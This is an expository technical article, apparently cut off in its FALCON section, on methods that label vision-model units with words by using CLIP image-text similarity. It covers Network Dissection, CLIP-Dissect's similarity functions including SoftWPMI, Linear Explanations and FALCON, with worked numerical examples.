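# Labelling units of vision models by CLIP image-text similarity

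## What does it mean to label a unit, and what does CLIP make possible?

Labelling units by CLIP image-text similarity describes the inside of a vision model in words. A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as input, for instance to classify it, and computes thousands of intermediate quantities on the way to its output. These methods attach a word or short phrase, such as "snow" or "nursery", to each quantity. They feed the model a large set of images, record the quantity's value on each one, and search for the word that best fits the images where the value is high. They judge the fit with CLIP, a model from OpenAI that scores how well a text matches a picture. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), by Oikarinen and Weng, developed this approach as a cheaper successor to methods that relied on people marking objects in images by hand.

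### Units, activations and probing images

In a convolutional network, long the standard design for vision models, each layer slides a set of learned filters over its input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called an activation map, with one number for each position in the image. A large number means that the filter's pattern is present at that position. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16, an image classifier, has 512 filters, so it produces 512 maps of 14 × 14 numbers for each image. A filter and its map are together called a channel, which is one kind of unit. A unit can also be a neuron in a vision transformer (a newer design that processes an image as a sequence of patches) or a learned direction that combines many neurons, as long as its response to an image can be reduced to one number.

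A channel's map has to be reduced to one number, which is the unit's activation on that image. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), a framework for testing unit labels, averages the map over all positions. Oikarinen and Weng do the same, though they note that any function from a map to a number would work. Averaging discards the location and extent of the response. A unit that returns 10 at four of its 196 positions and zero elsewhere has an activation of 40/196, or about 0.2, and so does a unit that returns 0.2 everywhere. A small object in a corner and a faint texture across the whole picture can therefore produce the same activation. Units in some transformer layers already return a single number, so *LINE* (2026), a recent labelling method, reads them directly.

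Researchers feed the model N probing images and record the unit's activation on each, which gives a list of N activations. A label is a guess at what the images with the highest activations have in common. It does not show whether the rest of the network uses the unit. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticizes the early labelling work on this point, arguing that a match between a unit and a concept does not show how removing the unit would affect the network's predictions.

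In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They forced units to output zero, one at a time, and measured how much accuracy fell for each scene class. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" were labelled snow, mountains, houses and trees. Without labels, they would have been identified only by index number. Removing these four of the layer's 512 units cut accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, on a test where guessing gives 50%.

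That is the main reason for wanting a word for every unit, but there are also more practical ones. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), which introduced a labelling method called MILAN, used labels to find units that respond to human faces in models whose training images had the faces blurred out. It also used them to find units that respond to printed text, and deleting those units made a classifier more robust on images with misleading text. People have written such labels for small networks by looking at each unit's top images, but Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) point out in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* that this does not scale to larger networks. The MILAN project paid for three people's descriptions of each of about 20,000 units, 60,000 descriptions in all, and these covered only some of the units in seven models.

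### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) was perhaps the first automatic procedure for labelling units. It treats each unit as a crude segmentation program, one that marks which pixels of an image belong to a dog or a lamp, and compares the unit's marks with marks made by people.

The human labels in the comparison come from Broden, a dataset that merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts: objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

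For each unit, the procedure first collects the activation map for every image in Broden. It then finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. Because each unit gets its own threshold, units with large activations have no advantage over units with small ones. The procedure next enlarges each map by interpolation to the resolution of the human annotations and keeps the pixels at or above the threshold. This gives a binary mask M_k(x) for unit k and image x.

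The score for unit k and concept c is the intersection over union (IoU) of this mask with the human mask L_c(x):

IoU(k, c) = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The numerator counts the pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts the pixels in at least one. Both sums run over the images that have at least one label in the same category as c. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score if that score exceeds 0.04; otherwise the unit gets no label.

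Suppose a unit's masks cover 6,000 pixels in total, the human masks for "dog" cover 10,000, and the two share 1,000. The union is 6,000 + 10,000 − 1,000 = 15,000 pixels, so the IoU is 1,000/15,000, or about 0.067. Now suppose "grass" covers 40,000 pixels and shares 1,500 with the unit. The union is 44,500 pixels and the IoU is about 0.034. The unit is labelled a dog detector, even though more of its pixels fall on grass, because dividing by the union lowers the score of a large concept that the unit mostly misses.

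An IoU cutoff of 0.04 looks very low, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* criticises the lack of explanation for it. Scores are low partly because the unit's mask holds only its top 0.5% of positions. If a concept covered 5% of the same pixels, a mask that fell entirely inside it would still score no more than 0.1. Bau and colleagues add that a different cutoff changes how many detectors they count in each network but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. That is a reasonable defence for comparing networks, which was their purpose, but it gives less support for relying on one unit's label. The best evidence that a unit with low overlap can still be a usable detector is a single case from the 2020 study, where a unit overlapped with airplanes at an IoU of only 9.0%. A simple threshold on that unit's peak activation separated airplanes from everything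 else with 85.6% balanced accuracy on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 object classes that the network had never trained on.

The 2017 work also tested whether single units deserve labels, and found that in at least one layer they are more interpretable than random mixtures of units. An earlier view held that the two would be equally interpretable. Bau and colleagues took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and applied a random rotation, which replaces them with 256 mixtures that carry the same information. The rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%.

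Oikarinen and Weng single out two limits of the method. First, somebody has to outline every concept by hand, pixel by pixel, including any new ones. Second, as a result, the list of concepts is fixed, and a unit that responds to something outside the list gets a poor label or none. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* gives the example of a unit for splashes of water, for which Broden has no clear equivalent. The problem seems to be worst in the early layers. When Bau and colleagues asked human raters about the units in AlexNet that people had found interpretable, the raters accepted 71% of Network Dissection's labels in the last convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. For phrases that people had written, the figures were 91% and 82%. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for Network Dissection in the first layer to Broden's colour and texture words, which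 could describe only a minority of that layer's units.

The 2020 version by Bau and colleagues eased the first limit by replacing the human masks with those of a segmentation model, so the probing images no longer needed annotations. It also changed the threshold from the top 0.5% to the top 1% and expanded the list to 1,825 concepts, most of them object parts. But people still had to annotate the images used to train the segmentation model, and a unit could only be labelled with a concept that model was trained to segment. Its masks were also far from perfect, with a mean IoU of only 23.4% on objects.

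### CLIP

CLIP offered a way around both limits, although its makers had built it for something else. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, wanted an image classifier whose categories anyone could change by typing new ones. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, called an embedding, so that a picture and a sentence become two arrows in one space. Their cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows:

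cos(I, T) = I · T / (‖I‖ ‖T‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, regardless of their lengths. The CLIP score of an image and a text is the cosine similarity between their CLIP vectors.

CLIP was trained on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with the text that accompanied it. People had already written this text for their own reasons, so nobody had to label the images for training. At each training step, CLIP computed the similarity of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs. Only 32,768 of the roughly one billion combinations were true pairs. Training raised the similarity of the true pairs and lowered that of all the others, which is why researchers call it contrastive.

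The trained model can classify images into categories it never saw as categories, which Radford and colleagues call zero-shot classification. The user supplies a list of candidate texts t_1, …, t_M. CLIP computes the cosine similarity of the image x with each and turns the M similarities into probabilities with a softmax:

p(t_j | x) = exp(s · cos(x, t_j)) / Σ_m exp(s · cos(x, t_m))

The factor s is the inverse of the temperature. CLIP learns s during training, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. It has a large effect because an image's cosine similarities to different texts tend to be close together. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.28 to "dog", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.20 to "car". With s = 1, the three probabilities are roughly 35%, 34% and 32%. With s = 100, they are about 95%, 5% and 0.03%. The probabilities add up to one over the list of texts the user supplies, so a high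 probability shows only that a text matches the image better than the others on the list.

On ImageNet, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy in this way. That matched the original ResNet-50, a standard classifier, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Wrapping each class name in the template "A photo of a {label}." raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, because the texts in CLIP's training data were mostly full sentences.

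### A CLIP score in place of an annotation

The central idea of these methods is that if CLIP can match photographs to a thousand class names about as well as a classifier trained on human labels, then its score for an image and a word can stand in for a person's judgement that the word applies to the image. Network Dissection needed Broden because it relied on labels showing where each concept, such as "dog", appears in an image. A CLIP-based method needs only the probing images' scores for "dog", and it can compute such scores for any word and any set of unlabelled photographs.

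Oikarinen and Weng mostly use the 20,000 most common English words as candidates, and one of their sets of probing images is the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs. Scoring every image against every word by hand would take a billion judgements. CLIP needs 50,000 passes through its image encoder and 20,000 through its text encoder, followed by a matrix multiplication to get all the scores.

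A CLIP score describes a whole image and doesn't show where in the image the dog is. A method that compares this score with a unit's response therefore needs the response as one number per image too, so it averages the unit's activation map, which discards location. Radford and colleagues report that zero-shot CLIP did poorly at counting objects, classifying satellite images and recognising tumours in lymph node tissue, so there is little reason to expect good labels for units that respond to such things.

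Two methods for labelling units without a fixed vocabulary appeared within a few months of each other, and one of them used CLIP. MILAN, from January 2022, trains a captioning model on its 60,000 human descriptions. It then writes a phrase for a new unit, choosing one that is likely given the image regions where the unit is most active and unlikely for units in general. CLIP-Dissect, from April 2022, needs no human annotators and trains nothing. It scores each word on a list against the unit's activations over the probing images. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) presented FALCON, which uses CLIP to match a unit's top images with captions from the web and then discards words that also fit similar images on which the unit's activation is low.

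*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) sorts the methods for vision models into those that use labelled concept data, those that generate text with a language model, and those that rely on CLIP. These categories have since become less distinct. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), for example, a generative model proposes candidate labels and a CLIP model chooses among them. The method labels both the channels of ordinary convolutional networks and sparse-autoencoder features, which are units obtained by re-expressing a layer's activations as a sparse combination of many learned directions.

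## How does CLIP-Dissect pick a word for a unit?

CLIP-Dissect takes three inputs: a vision model, a set of N probing images x_1, …, x_N, and a concept set of M candidate words t_1, …, t_M. For each unit, it compares the unit's N activations with each word's N CLIP scores on the same images and returns the word whose scores best match the activations. Oikarinen and Weng tested four ways of measuring this match on units with known labels, and the share labelled correctly ranged from about one in ten to about three in four, depending on the measure.

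### The three steps

The first step fills in the concept-activation matrix P, which has one row per image and one column per word. The entry for image x_i and word t_m is their CLIP score:

P(i, m) = cos(I_i, T_m)

Here I_i is CLIP's embedding of the image and T_m is its embedding of the word. The words go into CLIP without a template such as "A photo of a {label}." This step doesn't use the vision model, so the same matrix can be used for any number of models and layers.

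The second step runs the images through the vision model and records the activation vector of unit k:

q_k = [g(A_k(x_1)), …, g(A_k(x_N))]

A_k(x_i) is the unit's activation map on image x_i, and g is the summary function, normally the mean. Oikarinen and Weng used the maximum instead for one comparison with human descriptions of early-layer units. A small, strong response and a faint one across the whole image can have the same mean, but their maximums differ. For vision transformers, their released code does no pooling and uses only the unit's value at the first token.

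The third step scores every word against the unit with a similarity function, sim, and takes the highest:

label of unit k = the t_m with the largest sim(t_m, q_k; P)

Some word always has the highest score, so every unit gets a label, including units that respond to nothing a person could name.

### Cosine similarity and rank reorder

The simplest similarity function is the cosine between the word's column of P, written P_m, and the activation vector:

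sim(t_m, q_k; P) = P_m · q_k / (‖P_m‖ ‖q_k‖)

This cosine runs over the N images, while the cosine inside each entry of P runs over the dimensions of CLIP's embedding.

Plain cosine similarity works badly, and Oikarinen and Weng suspect that it puts too much weight on images that barely activate the unit. An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a unit returns 5 on ten photographs of zebras and 1 on 990 other photographs. The CLIP score of "zebra" is 0.30 on the zebra photographs. On the others it is 0.15 for half and 0.25 for the other half, perhaps because half of them show animals. The vague word "thing" scores 0.22 on every photograph. The cosine is about 0.923 for "zebra" and 0.934 for "thing", so the unit gets the label "thing". The high scores on the ten zebra photographs raise the cosine for "zebra", but its scores also vary across the other 990, where the unit's activation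 is constant, and this lowers the cosine by more.

Rank reorder compares orderings. It takes the unit's activations and rearranges them into the order that the word's CLIP scores give, which produces a new vector q'_k. The score is the negative distance between the two vectors:

sim(t_m, q_k; P) = −‖q'_k − q_k‖_p

Suppose a unit's activations on three images are 9, 4 and 1. If CLIP ranks the images in the same order for "dog", then q'_k equals q_k and the score is 0, the highest possible. If CLIP ranks them in the opposite order for "grass", then q'_k is (1, 4, 9), which differs from q_k by 8, 0 and 8. With p = 3, which Oikarinen and Weng use, the distance is the cube root of 512 + 512, or about 10.1, so "grass" scores −10.1.

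CLIP-Dissect applies rank reorder only to the 5% of images that activate the unit most. Order alone doesn't show whether a word fits these images, since a word could rank 2,500 pictures of dogs correctly while matching none of them well. The released code therefore divides the error by the square root of the word's average CLIP score on those images, a step that the published formula leaves out. As a result, the tested version favours words that both fit the images and order them correctly.

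### Weighted pointwise mutual information

WPMI (weighted pointwise mutual information) uses only B_k, the set of images that highly activate the unit. It scores a word higher when the word is probable for those images and improbable for other sets of images. Oikarinen and Weng took the idea from earlier work on image captioning.

WPMI needs probabilities, so each row of P goes through the softmax that CLIP uses for zero-shot classification, with a constant a in place of the scale factor s. This gives p(t_m | x_i), the probability of word t_m for image x_i. The probability that every image in B_k shows the concept is then the product of the separate probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

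log p(t_m | B_k) = Σ log p(t_m | x_i), over the images x_i in B_k

All logarithms here are natural. A word such as "photograph" fits every image, so this sum alone would rate it highly for every unit. WPMI corrects for that by subtracting a term for how well the word fits sets of images in general:

wpmi(t_m, q_k) = log p(t_m | B_k) − λ log p(t_m)

The weight λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, the score is the logarithm of p(t_m | B_k) / p(t_m). The score is positive when the word fits this unit's images better than it fits an average set.

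Nobody knows the true value of p(t_m), the probability that a word describes a random set of images. Oikarinen and Weng estimate it from the other units in the layer. They compute p(t_m | B_j) for each unit j in the layer C and take the average:

p(t_m) ≈ (1/|C|) Σ_j p(t_m | B_j)

CLIP-Dissect uses the top 28 images, a = 2 and λ = 0.6, because these values gave the best results on the final layer of a ResNet-50. The paper later compares the similarity functions on the same layer, so the comparison favours WPMI.

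WPMI has two weaknesses on paper. The size of B_k has to be fixed in advance, although one unit may respond to twenty images in the probing set and another to two hundred. The product is also unforgiving. A single image with a probability of one in a million adds −13.8 to the sum, and the formula sets no limit on how much one image can cost. (The code adds 0.0000001 to every probability, which stops the loss at about −16.1 per image.)

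### From WPMI to SoftWPMI

SoftWPMI keeps the structure of WPMI but treats membership of B_k as uncertain. Oikarinen and Weng assume that each unit has a true set B_k, which contains an image if and only if the image represents the unit's concept. Let X_i equal 1 if image x_i belongs to the set and 0 if it doesn't. The product over B_k can then run over all the probing images:

p(t_m | B_k) = Π p(t_m | x_i)^X_i

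An image outside the set contributes a factor of 1, since any number to the power 0 is 1. Now let m_i be the probability that x_i belongs to the set. The expected value of its factor is

m_i · p(t_m | x_i) + (1 − m_i) · 1 = 1 + m_i (p(t_m | x_i) − 1)

If the memberships are statistically independent, the expectation of the product equals the product of the expectations:

log E[p(t_m | B_k)] = Σ log(1 + m_i (p(t_m | x_i) − 1))

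An image with m_i = 0 drops out of this sum, and an image with m_i = 1 contributes log p(t_m | x_i), exactly as in WPMI. If every membership is 0 or 1, SoftWPMI's first term is the same as WPMI's. The second term is again an average over the layer:

soft_wpmi(t_m, q_k) = log E[p(t_m | B_k)] − λ log[(1/|C|) Σ_j E[p(t_m | B_j)]]

The independence assumption simplifies the formula, but it can't be literally true. The memberships come from ranking the images by activation. If the true set is always the top part of that ranking, the 50th image can belong to it only if the 1st does too, so the memberships depend on one another.

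Oikarinen and Weng let m_i fall linearly from 0.998 for the most highly activating image to 0.97 for the 100th, and set it to 0 for all the rest. They tried other choices and found that memberships based on rank worked best. They set a = 10 and λ = 1. The values of m_i are hard to defend as beliefs about membership. The ImageNet validation set has only 50 photographs per class, so at most about half of the top 100 images for a class's output unit can show that class. The formula still gives all 100 a membership of at least 0.97, and gives the 101st a membership of 0.

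The m_i values limit how much each image can lower a word's score. When p(t_m | x_i) is zero, the factor for image i is 1 − m_i, which is 0.002 at rank 1 and 0.03 at rank 100. An image can therefore lower a word's score by at most about 6.2 at rank 1 (log 0.002 ≈ −6.2) and about 3.5 at rank 100 (log 0.03 ≈ −3.5).

### A worked example: "stripes" or "zebra"

Suppose a unit has only three highly activating images, with memberships of 0.998, 0.985 and 0.97, and the candidate words are "stripes" and "zebra". "Stripes" fits all three images moderately, with a probability of 0.20 for each. "Zebra" fits the first two well (0.70 and 0.65) but the third badly (0.001). The table shows how much each image adds to the first term under WPMI (hard membership) and SoftWPMI (soft membership).

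| Image | Membership | "stripes", hard | "stripes", soft | "zebra", hard | "zebra", soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | −1.61 | −1.60 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| 2 | 0.985 | −1.61 | −1.55 | −0.43 | −0.42 |
| 3 | 0.97 | −1.61 | −1.50 | −6.91 | −3.47 |
| Sum | | −4.83 | −4.65 | −7.70 | −4.25 |

With hard membership, "stripes" scores much higher than "zebra" because the third image lowers the score of "zebra" by 6.91. With soft membership, that image's factor for "zebra" is 1 − 0.97 + 0.97 × 0.001, or about 0.031, so it lowers the score by only 3.47 and "zebra" comes out ahead. In this example, the result doesn't depend on the independence assumption. If the true set is instead always a top part of the ranking, with the same three memberships, the first terms are about −4.35 for "stripes" and −4.00 for "zebra".

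Whether "zebra" is the better label depends on the third image. If the image is unrelated to what the unit detects, SoftWPMI is right to ignore it. If it shows a striped shirt, the unit responds to stripes, and SoftWPMI has ignored evidence of that. Oikarinen and Weng report this confusion in the first layer of a ResNet-152, where CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" although it probably detects stripes. They don't trace the error to the similarity function.

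The second term can change the answer again. Suppose several other units in the layer respond to zebras and similar animals, so that the layer's average is 0.010 for "zebra" and 0.004 for "stripes". With λ = 1, the full scores are:

"stripes": −4.65 − log 0.004 = −4.65 + 5.52 = 0.87

"zebra": −4.25 − log 0.010 = −4.25 + 4.61 = 0.35

The unit gets the label "stripes". "Zebra" led by 0.40 on the first term, so "stripes" scores higher overall in any layer whose average for "zebra" is more than about 1.5 times its average for "stripes".

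### A label depends on the rest of the layer

With λ = 1, the SoftWPMI score is the logarithm of the ratio between how well a word fits this unit's images and how well it fits the images of the layer's units on average. CLIP-Dissect therefore picks the word that best distinguishes the unit from the other units in its layer, though another word may describe its images better.

A word's score for a unit depends on an average over all the units in the layer, so removing half of them can change the labels of the rest, even though their activations haven't changed. The average includes the unit itself, so a layer of one unit would give every word a score of exactly 0, and no score can exceed log |C|, where |C| is the number of units in the layer. For 1,000 units, that limit is about 6.9.

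The ratio also pushes labels towards specific words. Oikarinen and Weng count 118 dog-breed units among the 1,000 output units of an ImageNet classifier. If "dog" fits the images of all 118 units equally well, the layer's average for "dog" is at least 118/1,000 of its value for each of those units. The score of "dog" for each unit is then at most log(1,000/118), or about 2.1. A breed name that fits only one unit can in principle score 6.9. This helps in the final layer, where the correct label is the breed. In a hidden layer with many units that respond to dogs in general, it could give some of them labels that are too narrow.

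### What the cap does with a long list of words

The probabilities in the zebra example are much sharper than the ones CLIP-Dissect uses. For "stripes" to be 200 times as probable as "zebra" with a = 10, the two words' CLIP scores for the same image would have to differ by about 0.53, and scores for one image are usually much closer together.

Suppose the list has the usual 20,000 words, and the right word has a CLIP score of 0.28 for a photograph while the others have scores of about 0.18. With a = 10, the right word's probability is roughly e/20,000, or 0.00014, and a typical word's is 0.00005. Both are much smaller than the floor of 0.002, so at rank 1 the factor is about 0.00214 for the right word and 0.00205 for a typical one, a difference of only 4%.

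When p is this small, the logarithm is close to a straight line:

log(1 − m_i + m_i p) ≈ log(1 − m_i) + p · m_i / (1 − m_i)

The first part is the same for every word, so the second part decides how the words rank. It is a weighted sum of the word's probabilities across the images. The image at rank 1 has a weight of 499, the image at rank 100 has a weight of about 32, and the top ten images carry about a third of the total weight. SoftWPMI is derived as an estimate of the probability that all the images in a set show the concept, but with a long list of words it is closer to a weighted vote, in which an image that doesn't fit a word adds almost nothing.

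Hard WPMI also simplifies, because the logarithm of a softmax probability is a · P(i, m) minus a quantity that is the same for every word. Its first term therefore ranks words by their total CLIP score over the 28 images. With a = 2, an image whose CLIP score is 0.1 lower for one word than for a rival lowers that word's total by only 0.2 relative to the rival's. WPMI's lack of a floor is therefore a flaw in the formula, but it does little damage at the settings Oikarinen and Weng chose. It would matter at a = 100, the value CLIP's own classifier uses, which may be why a small value of a worked best for WPMI.

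### Which function works best

Oikarinen and Weng compared the four functions on the 1,000 output units of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, where each unit's correct label is its class name. They used four sets of probing images: the CIFAR-100 training set (small pictures of everyday objects and animals), Broden, the ImageNet validation set, and the last two combined. They measured accuracy with the 1,000 class names as the concept set. With the 20,000 common words, which often don't include the exact class name, they measured how close the chosen word was to the class name in the embedding space of mpnet, a sentence-embedding model. The table gives the averages over the four image sets and the accuracy on two of them. The cubed cosine in the last row is a later function, for which *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) reports the same measures.

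| Similarity function | Accuracy, average | Accuracy, ImageNet images | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 images | mpnet similarity, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 10.4% | 15.9% | 8.5% | 0.258 |
| Rank reorder | 68.4% | 89.8% | 36.3% | 0.426 |
| WPMI | 61.2% | 87.0% | 23.8% | 0.448 |
| SoftWPMI | 76.8% | 95.0% | 46.2% | 0.453 |
| Cubed cosine | 63.3% | 87.4% | 31.0% | 0.452 |

SoftWPMI has the highest accuracy on every image set, and its lead over WPMI is largest where the images are least suitable. With CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy is nearly double WPMI's. On the mpnet measure the two are close, and WPMI is slightly ahead with ImageNet images (0.530 against 0.526) and with the combined set (0.527 against 0.523). So with an open vocabulary, which is the usual case, the choice between hard and soft membership matters much less than one would expect from the accuracy figures. The large improvement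 comes from replacing plain cosine with any of the other similarity functions.

The outputs stored with the released code agree with the published accuracies to within half a percentage point and give more detail. With ImageNet images, plain cosine put the correct class in its top five for 43.8% of the units. The correct class ranked about 23rd out of 1,000 on average with cosine, compared with 1.2 with SoftWPMI.

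The test is limited because output units each have one known concept, which training assigned to them, and Oikarinen and Weng tuned at least the WPMI settings on these units. For hidden units, their evidence for choosing a function comes from eight units, which they labelled with both cosine and SoftWPMI. They judged that cosine described one of the eight adequately. That is enough to rule out plain cosine, but it doesn't show whether SoftWPMI is better than WPMI or rank reorder in hidden layers.

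### Cubed cosine

Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect in reverse to build concept bottleneck models. These models pass their decisions through a layer in which each unit stands for a named concept, so a person can read a prediction as a weighted sum of concepts. Building one used to require images with labels for every concept. Their method starts with a word and uses a similarity function to train a new unit, a weighted mixture of an existing network's outputs, until the unit's activations match the word's CLIP scores.

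Training of this kind works by small adjustments, so the similarity has to change smoothly as the unit's weights change. SoftWPMI doesn't, because its memberships depend on the ranking of the images, and a ranking changes in jumps. The replacement is a cosine with two changes. It first shifts and scales each list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, written with a bar, and then raises every entry to the third power:

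sim(t_m, q_k) = (q̄_k³ · P̄_m³) / (‖q̄_k³‖ ‖P̄_m³‖)

Subtracting the mean removes the constant part of the scores, which let "thing" win in the earlier example. Cubing makes the extreme images dominate. An image four standard deviations above the mean counts 64 times as much in each list as one that is one standard deviation above it. An odd power also keeps the sign, so images far below the mean still count as negative.

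In the example with ten zebra photographs and 990 others, "thing" now scores 0 and "zebra" scores about 0.61. Without cubing, subtracting the means would give "zebra" only 0.20, because its variation over the 990 other photographs would count heavily against it.

In the table, the cubed cosine is well behind SoftWPMI on accuracy and level with it on the mpnet measure. With Broden images it is ahead on mpnet (0.410 against 0.395). The cubed cosine score for a unit and a word always lies between −1 and 1, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the layer or on the other words in the list. A score of 0.5 therefore has a similar meaning in different layers, provided the probing images are the same. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues use this to discard concepts that their new units failed to learn, with a hand-chosen cutoff of 0.45. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as cat and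 truck, this removed five concepts: "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house" and "a wheel".

### The score as a measure of confidence

CLIP-Dissect labels every unit, so users need a way to tell good labels from bad ones. The winning word's score could serve this purpose. The outputs stored with the code include a test of this on ResNet-50's output units, which calculates the probability that a randomly chosen unit with a correct label has a higher score than a randomly chosen unit with a wrong one. An uninformative score would give 0.5. With ImageNet images, the probability was 0.92 for SoftWPMI, 0.72 for WPMI, 0.64 for rank reorder and 0.48 for cosine. SoftWPMI got only about 45 of the 1,000 labels wrong in that run, so its result is based on few errors. With CIFAR-100 images, SoftWPMI got more than half of the labels wrong, and the probability fell to 0.67. A high score is therefore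 much weaker evidence that a label is correct when the probing images differ from the model's training images.

Oikarinen and Weng count a hidden unit as interpretable if its label has a SoftWPMI score above 0.16. They chose the lowest cutoff for which the labels above it had an average human rating of at least 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1. Labels at or below the cutoff averaged 0.53. Of the units they examined, 77.8% in a ResNet-50 and 69.7% in a ResNet-18 were above the cutoff.

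A cutoff of 0.16 is reasonable for a long list of words, because scores then don't regularly come near the limit of log |C|. With the CLIP scores assumed earlier, a word that fits all of the top 100 images leads a typical word by only about 0.8 on the first term. Shorter lists give larger probabilities and therefore larger scores, so a cutoff found with 20,000 words shouldn't be reused with 1,000. *From Colors to Classes* (2025), which applies SoftWPMI to vision transformers, uses an adaptive threshold. Among the models it analyses, CLIP had an average threshold of 0.17 across layers, and about 309 units per layer passed it.

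*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SoftWPMI to measure how interpretable a whole set of units is, by averaging the highest score of each sparse-autoencoder feature over all features. It also uses the cubed cosine as a training loss. Because each feature's SoftWPMI score depends on the rest of the layer, so does the average. If ten features in a set all respond to zebras, none of them can score more than log(|C|/10) for "zebra", however clearly each one responds. A set can therefore score higher partly because its features are more varied, and the maximum score differs between sets of different sizes.

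### From one word to a weighted list

SoftWPMI uses only 100 images per unit, so its labels describe a unit's strongest responses. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network those images account for. They set each unit of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and summed the sizes of the resulting changes in accuracy and loss across the ImageNet validation images. On average, the 100 images that activate a unit most accounted for 1.5% of its total effect, and the top half of the images accounted for 77%.

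The 100 images are 0.2% of the validation set and account for 1.5% of the unit's effect, so each has about 7.6 times the effect of an average image. In the last group of layers the factor is about 10. High activations matter more than others, but there are so few of them that a label that fits them perfectly can leave nearly all of the unit's effect unexplained.

Their alternative, Linear Explanations, replaces the search for one best word with a regression. It predicts the unit's activation on every image as a weighted sum of concepts:

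activation on x ≈ w_1 · p(c_1 | x) + w_2 · p(c_2 | x) + …

The method first fits a regression over the whole concept set, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. It then builds a short explanation one concept at a time. At each step it tries the ten remaining concepts with the largest weights and keeps the one that improves the prediction most. It stops at ten concepts, or earlier if another concept would improve the prediction too little. It uses 70% of the probing images for fitting and the rest for choosing settings and testing.

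CLIP-Dissect's softmax makes the words' probabilities for each image sum to 1, so "dog" and "grass" can't both get high probabilities for an image that shows a dog and a lawn. Oikarinen and Weng instead use SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP but trained to classify each image-text pair separately as a match or not. They pass its similarity through a sigmoid, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and fit two constants so that the results agree with ImageNet's class labels and their broader categories. Each word's probability then doesn't depend on the other words in the list.

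A single label can miss part of what a unit responds to. One unit in the last group of layers of the ResNet-50 responds to snow and skiing at high activations, and its explanation includes "snowmobile", "ski" and "sled". At lower activations it responds to dog-like animals, which a label based on the top 100 images would leave out.

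## How do FALCON and later methods separate a unit's concept from what appears beside it?

The images that activate a unit most strongly usually share more than the unit's concept. Cats often sit in cardboard boxes, so a unit that responds to cartons may have a cat in most of its top images, and "cat" may then match those images better than "carton". *Contrastive Semantic Projection* gives this example and a similar one with spiderwebs. Nearly all the top images of one sparse-autoencoder feature showed a spider in a web, and methods that used only those images labelled it "spider" or "garden spider". But images of spiders barely activated it, and its fifth-strongest image showed a web with no spider.

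CLIP-Dissect does little to avoid labelling a carton unit "cat" when cats appear beside the cartons. If a photograph of a cat without a carton leaves the unit inactive, that is evidence that the unit responds to cartons rather than cats. SoftWPMI does not use such photographs, and its correction for the rest of the layer lowers the score of "cat" only to the extent that other units respond to cats. Linear Explanations does use weakly activating images. FALCON and Contrastive Semantic Projection use contrastive images, which resemble the highly activating ones but activate the unit weakly, to remove what the two sets share.

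### From activations to captions in FALCON

FALCON mainly labels the final layer of self-supervised models, which learn from images without class labels. Its probing images are the ImageNet validation set. CLIP-Dissect takes a fixed number of highly activating images for each unit, but FALCON takes every image above a threshold α:

T_i = { j : h_ji > α }

Here h_ji is the activation of unit i on image j, after scaling each image's list of activations to length 1. Kalibhat and colleagues set α at the mean of all activations plus 16 standard deviations. They study only units whose activation exceeds α on more than ten images.

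FALCON then crops each image to the hottest region of a heat map made by GradCAM, a standard visualisation technique that uses the gradient of the unit's activation. This restores some of the location information that averaging throws away. Cropping can remove an object on the other side of the picture, but not a cat sitting in the carton.

FALCON gets its words from the captions in LAION-400M, a very large collection of images and captions from the web. For each crop, it keeps the five captions with the highest CLIP scores and collects their nouns, noun phrases, verbs and adjectives. It drops stop words, anything with digits or special characters, and words such as "photo", "picture" and "background".

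### The Word Score

FALCON ranks the remaining words by their Word Score:

Word Score(w) = (1/|T_i|) Σ_q max_p C^w(q, p)

C^w(q, p) is the CLIP score of crop q with its p-th caption if that caption contains the word w, and 0 otherwise. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08.

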